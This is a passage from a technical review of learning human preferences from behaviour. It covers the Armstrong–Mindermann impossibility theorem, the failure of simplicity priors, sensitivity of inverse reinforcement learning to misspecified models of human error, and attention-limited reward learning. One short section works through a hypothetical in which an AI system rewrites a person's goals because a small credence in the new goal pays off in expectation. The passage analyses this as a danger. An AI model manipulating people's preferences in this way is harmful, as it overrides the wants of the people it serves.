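Christiano also doubted that anyone could write the error model by hand. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and describing how they all fall short of a person's goals may be no easier than describing human behaviour completely. Asking what the brain is optimising doesn't help, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, rather than what the person wants. He thought simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving somewhere, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

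The argument assumes that a person's behaviour can be divided into aims and mistakes, but Christiano thought cognitive science might well show that the question is not well defined.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this into a theorem. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy. They assume that an observer knows the person's whole policy π and how the environment works, and wants to find *p* and *R*. A pair fits if *p*(*R*) = π.

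**Theorem.** For every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* gives *p*(*R*) = π.

**Proof.** Let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π. ∎

Any planner that can produce the person's policy π does so for at least one reward function. An observer can therefore choose almost any theory of the person's rationality and find a reward function that, combined with it, predicts the same behaviour. For example, every behaviour model is Boltzmann-rational if its own log-probabilities are used as the reward.

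The problem doesn't depend on the strange planner used in the proof. Suppose Alice eats cake every day, and she either prefers cake, prefers fruit, or doesn't care. A planner specifies whether she would eat cake or fruit in each of these cases, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners. For each preference, four of the eight planners lead her to eat cake. An observer who considers all eight equally likely, whatever her preference, will therefore give cake a probability of 50% in all three cases. By Bayes' rule, seeing her eat cake won't change this observer's beliefs about her preference.

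Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that fit any policy and call them "degenerate" because the pairs contain no real information about what the person wants. The table shows these pairs for Alice, along with a more ordinary explanation in which she prefers fruit but eats cake out of habit.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What a helper who maximises this reward serves |
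|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: eats cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Fruit |
| Habitual: eats cake unless fruit is better by more than 1 | 0 | 1 | Fruit |

With more states and actions, the greedy pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person would do and 0 for everything else. A helper who maximises that reward imitates the person, the outcome Christiano described. The anti-greedy pair implies that the person gets everything wrong, so the helper should avoid whatever they would do. The indifferent pair places no limits on the helper.

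Ben's bedtimes were also ambiguous, but an experiment could separate his two reward functions because they predicted different behaviour once he had the medicine. No experiment can separate Alice's four pairs, because the policy already includes what she would do in every experiment and all four pairs agree with it.

#### How bad the wrong answer can be

Regret is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best policy for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues from 2017, which states that whatever policy π an AI system follows,

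max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*)

If every reward function remains possible, for at least one of them the system does at least half as badly as the worst policy could do for any reward function.

For any reward function *R*, let best(*R*) and worst(*R*) be the most and least that any policy can earn, and let *V*(π, *R*) be what policy π earns. The regret of π is best(*R*) − *V*(π, *R*). If the true reward is −*R* instead, the worst policy becomes the best one, and the regret is *V*(π, *R*) − worst(*R*). The two regrets add up to best(*R*) − worst(*R*), the largest possible regret for *R*, so at least one of them is at least half of that. If *R* is the reward function with the largest gap between best and worst, then π's regret under either *R* or −*R* is at least half the largest regret possible under any reward function.

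If rewards for Alice's lunch range from −1 to 1, a helper who always serves cake could incur a regret of 2, the largest possible, if she loves fruit and hates cake. Choosing by coin toss lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1 per lunch, and no other rule does better. This is a bound on the worst case rather than a forecast, and any assumption that rules out enough reward functions can improve it.

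#### Manipulated behaviour

The choice of pair also affects what counts as manipulation. A complete policy includes what someone would do after seeing a misleading advertisement, or even after brain surgery. If we assume the person is always rational, whatever they do afterwards must be what they want in those circumstances. But the same behaviour also fits the assumption that their wants stayed the same and somebody overrode them.

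Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a system could change what a person wants, even a small probability that the new goal counts can be dangerous. Suppose the system can earn 10 units of reward for a person by leaving them alone. It could also give them a goal that is very easy to satisfy, which is worth 100 units if the new goal counts but only 9.5 by the person's original reward. If the system gives a 1% probability to the new goal counting, changing the person has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4 units. This is more than 10, so the system would change them.

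### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Most people would reject the anti-greedy explanation of Alice's lunch for this reason. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a general preference for simplicity would be enough to find the right pair.

They measured an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. One standard way to turn this into a prior is to halve a candidate's plausibility for every extra bit.

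Suppose the shortest program for Alice's complete policy has a billion bits. Given any pair that fits, a programmer can produce her policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much shorter than a billion bits, or it would provide a shorter program for the policy. A programmer can also build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few extra lines of code. For the indifferent pair, these lines ignore the reward and run the policy. For the greedy pair, they give an action 1 if the policy would choose it and 0 if not, then select the highest score. So for every pair (*p*, *R*) that fits,

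*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(π) + *a* ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a* + *b*

Here *a* and *b* are the lengths of the extra instructions. They don't depend on how complicated Alice is, so the degenerate pairs are always within a constant of the simplest pair that fits.

A second result concerns reversed preferences. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that reverses the reward before using it, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

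(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The reversed pair fits Alice's behaviour just as well, and describing it takes only two extra minus signs. If the right account is that Alice wants to be healthy but is sometimes careless, another account of almost the same length says that she wants to be ill but usually acts against that goal. The minus signs might add a few bits to the description, but a programmer can often avoid them, for example by writing "choose the lowest" instead of "choose the highest". Which account is shorter depends on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with Alice.

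Several obvious fixes don't work. Limiting the reward's complexity doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the greedy pair, whose planner is a one-line search. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't exclude a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, since the indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

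### The unproved step

These results show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be, but not that they are simpler than the right one. Even a small difference in length matters. If the right pair and a degenerate pair differ by 20 bits, a prior that halves with every extra bit will favour whichever pair is shorter by about a million to one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the description of a "reasonable" pair is longer. By "reasonable" they mean that the pair matches human judgements about which behaviour is rational. They can't define this precisely, because doing so would probably solve the whole problem. They give three arguments for the conjecture.

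First, a reasonable pair must contain a huge amount of detail about human biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair is therefore complex, but so is the policy, because it also has to get everyone's spending right.

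The second argument is better. A reasonable pair contains information that the policy lacks, because it also specifies how large a mistake the person makes in every situation. People judge these mistakes differently. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate a standard axiom of decision theory, and some change their minds after hearing the arguments. A pair that settles these questions must include one particular answer to each. Armstrong later made this the main argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, which concludes that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy.

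However, the shortest description that produces a set of data can contain more information than the data. The laws of motion and the starting positions of the planets take far less space than a table of every position over a thousand years, yet we can also use them to work out what would have happened if Mars had been heavier. Physics has degenerate explanations too, such as the proposal that the universe began empty and that its only law is a complete list of everything that happens. Physicists can ignore this proposal because the real laws appear to be much shorter than the list. If people's behaviour really comes from a planner and a reward, the right pair might likewise be shorter than the degenerate ones.

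The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate aims from mistakes and haven't found one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this indicative rather than a proof. It is weak evidence about the shortest program, because nobody has managed to search the possible programs and no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

The conjecture is probably true, mainly because of Christiano's point about how the brain works. If decisions come from many interacting processes, the shortest program for someone's behaviour may simulate those processes without any part that corresponds to a reward function. A programmer would then need extra code to say which processes express the person's aims. But this argument depends on facts about the brain that nobody has established.

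### Choosing a different programming language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable planner-reward pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Occam's razor would then give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which it takes little code to apply a planner to a reward, reverse a pair or build a degenerate pair from a policy. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language in general is an old, unsolved problem.

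When the aim is prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. If a language makes the wrong theory 100 bits shorter than the right one, enough data will still correct for this, provided the wrong theory keeps making worse predictions. But all the pairs that fit a person's policy make identical predictions, so no amount of data can offset a difference in their lengths. Anyone who designs a language in which the reasonable pair is short must already know what is reasonable. They are making a normative assumption about which choices are good or mistaken, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

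### Looking inside the brain

The theorem is about behaviour, so one reply is to study what produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. A player with a very strong hand calls, so whoever has the better cards wins the money. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but her opponent has been playing as if he holds it. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the winning cards.

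These two explanations have exactly opposite reward functions. But suppose we could read the program she runs. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 50%. Another estimates her chance of winning from her opponent's behaviour and calls if that chance is below 50%. Both programs call in this hand, but they seem to reflect different goals.

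This escapes the theorem because the observer is using information that isn't in the policy, but it works only if we know what the parts of the program mean. The variable that appears to represent her chance of winning may have a helpful name in the code, but neurons have no labels. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't unless we also had a function that takes a brain state and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

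In an online discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong suggested that such a function could start from people's mental models, in which they imagine situations and label some outcomes as better than others. A commenter objected that we would still have to decide which labels belong to the person. When you imagine what a friend wants, for example, the labels in your brain express the friend's preferences, not yours. The commenter expected most neuroscientists to say that they couldn't do this within ten years, but was nonetheless more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning values. Armstrong agreed that the approach requires a normative assumption that these labels correspond to what the person really prefers.

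Researchers can examine an AI model's internal activity far more easily than a brain's, but finding something like a preference inside Centaur would be weak evidence that the people it predicts have the same preference. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing a decision task better than Llama's did. But Da Pelo and colleagues obtained high agreement with brain scans from models that had not been trained on the task. They argue that such agreement can arise because the model and the person are responding to the same task, even if they share no mechanism.

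### How people read one another

We infer what other people want all the time, and often agree about it. We would expect to learn what the poker player wants by watching her for longer. We could see how she responds when her opponent flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards.

Armstrong replies that these observations help only because we already assume a lot about how people work. In theory, an agent could want love but behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. We don't take this possibility seriously because such an agent doesn't fit our idea of a human being. People largely share these assumptions, which is why they tend to agree that someone is angry, or that being drunk makes people less rational. Armstrong therefore describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and suggests that AI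 systems could use the assumptions people already make about each other.

People who share an assumption also share its errors, so they can agree and still be wrong. The commenter raised a version of this problem. Suppose I believe you want one thing, but would conclude that you want another if I had more time and information. A system that copied my current way of reading you would copy my mistake. To correct it, the system would need an error model for me that describes how my reasoning falls short. The commenter added that people's assumptions are as hard to identify from behaviour as their preferences.

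Armstrong accepted that finding these assumptions is no easier than finding preferences directly, but he did not think either task was impossible. The theorem is compatible with that view, because it proves that behaviour alone is never enough but does not establish how much else is needed. People's success at working out what others want suggests that fairly ordinary assumptions can be enough for everyday purposes.

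## How far does a wrong model of human error distort the inferred preferences?

No model of human error will be exactly right, but for simple one-off choices, a model that is nearly right about people's mistakes is also nearly right about what they want. A modeller who assumes that Alice has no habit of choosing cake will report her preference for cake as *d* + *h* rather than *d*, so the error is exactly *h*. If she prefers fruit by one unit and her habit is worth 0.1, the modeller concludes that she prefers fruit by 0.9. The modeller picks the wrong food only if the habit is stronger than the preference.

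Choices that affect later choices are less forgiving, at least in the worst case.

### Which mistakes do no harm

Suppose a person has reward function *R*\* and planner *g*, and a modeller observes the resulting policy, *g*(*R*\*). The modeller assumes a different planner, *f*, and looks for a reward function *R*ₕ that would produce the same policy, so that *f*(*R*ₕ) = *g*(*R*\*). In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out when *R*ₕ will be good enough, assuming unlimited data so that only the wrong planner could cause errors.

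The weaker of their two standards requires *R*ₕ and *R*\* to have the same best policies. The stronger one requires them to rank every pair of policies the same way, which matters when the best policy is unavailable and a helper has to choose among the rest. The table gives their conditions for three common planners.

| Assumed planner | *R*ₕ has the right best policies if | *R*ₕ ranks all policies correctly if |
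|---|---|---|
| Optimal: the person only takes best actions | The planner is exactly right | Almost never, even if the planner is right |
| Boltzmann: noisy now, but plans as if later choices will be perfect | The person sometimes takes every action, and the likeliest actions in each state are the best ones | The planner is right except for the noise level σ |
| Maximum-entropy: noisy now, and allows for noise later | No simple condition | The planner is right except for the noise level σ |

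The optimal planner model does badly because it doesn't allow for mistakes. If Alice usually takes cake but once takes fruit by accident, a modeller who assumes she always chooses the best option has to conclude that she values fruit as much as cake. A wrong noise level is harmless because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number.

The Boltzmann planner gets the best policies right whatever the size and pattern of people's mistakes, provided that no mistake becomes more common than the right choice. Some human biases break this condition, as Alice's habit does if she really prefers fruit.

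None of the three planners is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about what the person's actions lead to. But in the 2023 test, even the smallest change in the ranking counted as a failure. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking, and left the question for later work.

### How large the error can be

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the STARC distance to measure how much two reward functions differ. This measure removes the parts of each reward function that never affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping. It then scales what remains to length 1 and takes half the distance between the results. Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't work because the size of the difference can be misleading. Doubling every reward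 changes the numbers a lot without changing the ranking, while rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 for eating cake are almost equal but lead to opposite choices.

A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The paper describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, or unrelated, but by its formula 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart. The measure is useful because it bounds regret from above and below. If the distance is small, optimising the wrong reward function can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If it is large, some choice between policies made using the wrong reward function loses a large share of that gap.

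By this measure, the 2023 presumption was wrong. If actions have any effect on what happens next, any mistake in the discount factor, however small, can produce an error of 0.5 or very close to it. The theorem covers any planner that is unaffected by shaping, including all three in the table.

The proof shifts reward between today and tomorrow, as in this example. Suppose Dana can take a training course that loses her 901 units of reward today and brings 1,000 tomorrow. On reflection she would count tomorrow at 0.91 of today, so the course is worth −901 + 910 = 9 units. When she decides, she is slightly more impatient and counts tomorrow at 0.90. The course then seems to be worth −901 + 900 = −1, and with σ = 1 she takes it only 27% of the time. A modeller who assumes that she decides using 0.91 will infer that the course is worth −1 to her and advise her to skip it, so she would miss out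 on 9 units.

The error here is the mistake in the discount factor multiplied by the later reward, 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If both amounts were a thousand times smaller, the error would be 0.01 and hardly matter. The theorem allows errors this bad because it sets no limit on how large rewards can be or how nearly they can cancel.

Wrong assumptions about the consequences of actions do similar damage. Skalse and Abate imagine someone walking on a grid who believes the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to land them straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these landings. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and +2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the signs are reversed for steps to the left, the two reward functions produce identical behaviour. But if the floor is actually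 dry and the person lands where they aim, going right earns more under the first reward function, while going left earns more under the second.

A further theorem covers small changes to the policy from any source, including the sampling error in a finite record. No planner is robust to such changes if it is continuous, meaning that slightly different rewards lead to slightly different behaviour. This is easiest to see when someone is almost indifferent. If Alice prefers cake to fruit by 0.001 units, she chooses cake 50.025% of the time, and if she prefers fruit by the same amount, she chooses cake 49.975% of the time. A bias that shifts her choices by only 0.05 percentage points could therefore make one preference look like the opposite one.

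If the noise level is known, a nearly even split between two options shows that the person is almost indifferent, so a mistake about which one they prefer does little harm. If the noise level is unknown, the person may care a great deal about the outcome but choose erratically. Excluding tiny reward functions doesn't solve this problem, because shaping can make a reward function as large as we like without affecting any decision.

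These results all describe the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to prove them. Skalse and Abate point out that narrowing the set of candidate reward functions might remove the bad pairs. For example, if we knew that only one event in the environment carried reward, the discount factor would no longer affect which policies are best. But it is difficult to make sure that the narrower set still contains the person's real reward function.

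### When the error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They represented the reward function as a list of numbers, θ, and measured the error in the planner by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(true probability / assumed probability) over what the person actually does, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

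Hong and colleagues began with a negative result. If actions vary continuously, then for any dataset and any assumed planner, there is a true planner that has an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the assumed one but makes the squared error in θ more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 1 like high numbers, and people with θ near 0 like low ones. The data consist of one choice, the number 1, so the modeller infers that θ is near 1. But this person has θ near 0 and wildly overrates a tiny range of numbers around 1. The range is so narrow that the bias barely changes the overall probabilities. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the bias has to affect exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

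Their positive result rules out such cases with two assumptions. The first is that the data single out one value of θ. The second, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as θ changes, by at least some amount *c*. Roughly, once a higher reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising the reward further never makes them switch back. Then

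average squared error in θ ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL divergence

where the right-hand side counts only the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, a modeller picks the θ that minimises the average surprise of the observed actions, where an action's surprise is −ln(assumed probability). Average surprise is lowest under the true probabilities, and at the true θ the assumed planner exceeds this minimum by exactly the KL divergence. The fitted θ can therefore reduce average surprise from its value at the true θ by at most this divergence. Strong log-concavity means that average surprise rises by at least *c*/2 times the squared distance from the fitted θ, so the true θ can't be far away.

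The multiplier can be large, which weakens the guarantee. For Alice's lunches, *c* is the smallest possible value of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability of choosing cake. If her preference might be anywhere from −3 to 3, *c* is about 0.045 and the multiplier is 44. Hong and colleagues also show that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the mistake in the discount factor, but this constant is large too. With two actions, rewards no greater than 1, and a discount factor of 0.90 mistaken for 0.91, their upper bound on the divergence is 4.4, roughly the divergence between a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 99.997%.

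Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

#### Experiments with simulated and human errors

Since the guarantee is loose, their experiments are arguably better evidence. They used three small simulated mazes in which a safer stopping point was worth 1 and the modeller had to infer the reward for reaching a goal. The simulated people either undervalued the future or underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, but the modeller assumed neither bias. In all three mazes, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the KL divergence, and small divergences gave small errors.

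The team then used Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the modeller had to infer where the landing pad was. They found the same pattern with simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning the game. They also collected games from 10 human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour, then tested a series of assumed planners ranging from a near-optimal player to this imitation. The closer the assumed planner was to the imitation, the more accurately the modeller located the pad. Skalse and Abate cite a similar result from a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which wrong assumptions about the planner caused large errors that shrank as the assumptions became more accurate.

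These experiments show that a wrong model of human error doesn't always badly distort the inferred preferences, but the conditions were favourable. Each experiment inferred a single number, and the rest of the reward function was already correct. In the human test, each better planner mixed in more of the right answer. Correcting one bias in a model while leaving another in place may not bring us closer to the truth so steadily.

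#### Do the two results conflict?

Hong and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's, because the two cover different cases. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single answer, which excludes the shaping that Skalse and Abate use to build their counterexamples. They also limit the size of rewards. Dana's course fits within their bound, but only because a reward limit of 1,000 makes the bound a thousand times looser. They measure error by the distance between parameters, which Skalse and Abate criticise because reward functions that are close together can still make opposite actions optimal. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist.

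The hopeful result is more relevant to a designer who knows the form of the reward function and needs to estimate a few numbers. A preference specification is meant to cover outcomes the person has never faced, so its form is largely unknown and the pessimistic result is more relevant. However, the pessimistic result doesn't show how often real human biases come close to the bad cases.

### Options the person never considered

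An error model also includes assumptions about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts, even though her purchase reveals nothing about which packet she would prefer.

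Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava, and gave a robot various wrong assumptions about which routes each person had considered. They compared its results with those of a robot given the correct set of routes. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot usually did equally well. Some mistakes cancel out on average. If the person would choose the same route from either of two sets, mistaking the first set for the second does exactly as much harm as the reverse mistake does good.

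The worst results came when only the robot had considered the best route and the person had considered routes that the robot had not. Mean regret was then 2.06, and in one case it reached 24.7. When the robot's set included everything the person had considered, plus a better route, mean regret was only 0.23. In the first situation, the person's choice can be the worst route in the robot's set, which leads the robot to conclude that the person wanted a long walk through lava when they wanted the opposite.

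Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming that people considered many options, because a large set probably includes some worse than the one chosen. This is sensible for routes, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot mistakenly included a packet the shopper hadn't seen.

### When people don't look closely

People can also see both options and miss what distinguishes them. This matters for chatbots, because developers often train them on human comparisons. A person picks which of two answers they think is better, and a reward model learns from these choices to score answers. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one answer over the other equal the difference between their scores.

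Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces this with

log-odds = default + attention × reward difference

The reward difference is how much better the person would judge one answer to be than the other after considering everything relevant. Attention is a multiplier, zero or higher, that depends on how easy the difference is to notice. The default is any pull towards one answer that has nothing to do with its quality, such as its position on the screen. Alice's lunch is a special case in which attention is 1 and the default is her habit. Xing motivates the formula with an economic theory in which people gather information only when it is worth the effort, although the theory doesn't strictly imply the version he applies to comparisons.

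People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few of them notice, as when the other is fluent but contains a subtle, serious error. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

#### Every majority right, the ranking wrong

Uneven attention can also put the answers in the wrong order. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and no defaults. B and C might be almost identical drafts with one obvious difference, while A has a different layout and is harder to compare with either. The table sets the example's free scale to 0.1.

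| Comparison | True reward difference | Attention | Observed log-odds | People choosing the better answer | Log-odds in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.06 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.33 |

The majority is right every time. But no set of scores can match all three results, because if A beats B by 0.1 and B beats C by 0.5, then A should beat C by 0.6, and it beats C by only 0.1. The Bradley–Terry model has to compromise. When preferences are this weak and each pair is equally common, fitting the model is almost the same as minimising the squared errors. With C's score fixed at 0, the scores *a* and *b* for the other two minimise

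(*a* − *b* − 0.1)² + (*a* − 0.1)² + (*b* − 0.5)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2*a* − *b* = 0.2 and 2*b* − *a* = 0.4, so *a* is about 0.27 and *b* about 0.33. The model ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and most people who compared the two chose A. The model overrates B because B's advantage over C is so easy to see.

Counting majorities would have given the right order here, but with defaults a majority can be wrong too. Xing shows that any rewards can fit the comparisons if the defaults are free to vary, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in a different setting.

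#### Votes on real chatbots

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. After he dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models remained. He found that 4.2% of the pattern in the log-odds could not be reproduced by any set of scores. Chance alone would produce some inconsistency, but in simulations where every model had a single true score, the average was 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2% or more.

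This is good evidence against a single score per model, but only weak evidence for the attention theory. The votes combine many people and many kinds of question, so the same pattern could appear if one model were better at code and another at poetry. The effect is also small, and it is not significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.06) when ties count as half a win for each side.

#### Why more votes don't help

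In the three-answer example, more votes would only increase the probability the model assigns to B being better than A. The percentages in the table are already exact, so the error comes from how the model infers preferences from them.

Even when the interpretation is right, low attention makes votes very uninformative. Suppose there are no defaults, we know the attention multiplier, and we only want to find out which of two answers is better when they differ by one unit. Xing's lower bound implies that, to be wrong at most 5% of the time, any method needs at least 4 votes if attention is 1, at least 325 if attention is 0.1, and more than 32,000 if attention is 0.01. If attention is zero, people vote at random and no number of votes is enough.

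When the attention multiplier is unknown, we can infer only the total log-odds from votes, as with Alice's lunches. However many votes we collect, we can't distinguish a small difference that everyone sees from a large one that almost everyone misses.

The missing information has to come from something other than the votes. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The right answers were known because the experimenters had set the angles. The attention multiplier, which here also includes eyesight and effort, varied sixfold between people judging the same kind of bars, from 0.45 to 2.70. An extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as moving it one step closer to the target on the experiment's scale.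 Xing treats this as a default, though people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

Response times gave more information than choices about how much closer one bar was than the other. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. A single response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is still little but 350 times as much as a choice.

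Xing recommends that companies record response times when they collect comparisons. This would take little effort and could help identify choices between options that people value almost equally. It is less clear whether response times would reveal the differences people overlook, because someone who misses a subtle error may choose quickly and confidently. The bar comparisons don't test this, since the difference between the bars was always in plain view. A more direct remedy is to increase people's attention, for example by giving them tools that point out possible errors before they vote.

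## Can the model of human error be learned, and from what evidence?

Researchers can learn a model of human error from data only if they first assume something about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong calls this a normative assumption. His post *Normative assumptions* defines it as anything that favours one planner-reward pair over another when both predict the same behaviour, so no observation can supply it. Armstrong therefore treats it as part of the definition of what a person wants, and asks whether we would judge that definition to be good.

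Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, makes the stronger claim that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation we choose to adopt, not a fact about the world. One reader of the earlier post objected that it assumes moral anti-realism. If there is a fact about what someone really values, a normative assumption can be true or false, but we still couldn't determine which from behaviour.

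Armstrong's main example is regret. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal probability, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. They control only what they say, so their behaviour on its own shows at most what they want to say. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, we can infer that they want the sword.

Even this doesn't establish that they are rational, because they might want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail completely at lying. But if they can also act to make getting the sword more likely, consistently do so, and then say they are glad to have it, it is simpler to explain them as rational than as bungling everything they do. Simplicity couldn't identify preferences on its own, but it helps once the assumption is in place.

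People also say they are happy with a present when they are not, for example because their grandmother is watching. If we assume that expressed regret is accurate only in some contexts, we have to specify them, and a long list of exceptions brings back the problem of telling biases from values.

### Judgements that people share

Armstrong's broader proposal, in *Humans interpreting humans*, is to use the judgements about one another that people agree on, such as who is angry or too drunk to plan well. The angry or drunk person would usually agree too, just as a friend who tells you an intimate secret would agree that they trust you. Armstrong explains this agreement by suggesting that people use much the same mental machinery to understand themselves and one another. His normative assumption is that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what these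 really are.

The judgements depend on framing, however. A companion post, also called *Normative assumptions*, compares anchoring, the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay, with two variations. In one, the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and the complimented buyers pay more. In the other, the seller does the same while the exchange is broadcast to the world. The change in price could be identical in all three cases. Armstrong would call the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. He is judging which parts of the situation should matter to a buyer, and the prices don't contain that information. As one commenter pointed out, someone who enjoyed anchoring on numbers could sensibly pay extra for it.

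Armstrong accepts that these judgements vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person, and that different cultures would resolve the conflicts very differently. The proposal therefore looks strongest for cases like drunkenness, where hardly anyone disagrees. It helps much less in deciding whether someone who gave up a career to look after a parent made a mistake. Unfamiliar cases are also a problem. *Why we need a theory of human values* warns that in extreme and unprecedented situations, people's choices, stated preferences and regrets could all conflict with one another.

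### Inferring false beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built two kinds of mistake into the planner and inferred them together with the preferences. One is a false belief, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. The other is inconsistency over time, which they represented with hyperbolic discounting, where a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, and *d* is the delay. If *k* is 0.2 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth about $92 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28 today and $100 in 30 days only $14.29, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

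Unlike a naive planner, a sophisticated planner foresees such changes of mind. Suppose someone with *k* = 1 per step wants to eat at a vegetarian café seven steps away, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop after five steps. A doughnut brings 10 units of utility at once and −8 one step later, or 2 in total. The café meal brings 2 units at once and 4 one step later, or 6 in total. From the starting point, the meal is worth 0.69 and the doughnut 0.52, so a naive planner sets off for the café along the shortest route. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal 1.67, so the naive planner goes in. A sophisticated planner takes a nine-step route that avoids the shop, because a meal nine steps away is worth 0.56 from the starting point, still more than the doughnut.

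Evans and colleagues put a prior over utilities, beliefs, type of planner, discount rate and noise, then inferred them all together using Bayes' rule. In one test, a simulated person ate at the doughnut shop on two trips and took the long way round to the café on a third. The model gave a 59% probability that this person prefers the café. A model that didn't allow for time-inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the café trip only as noise.

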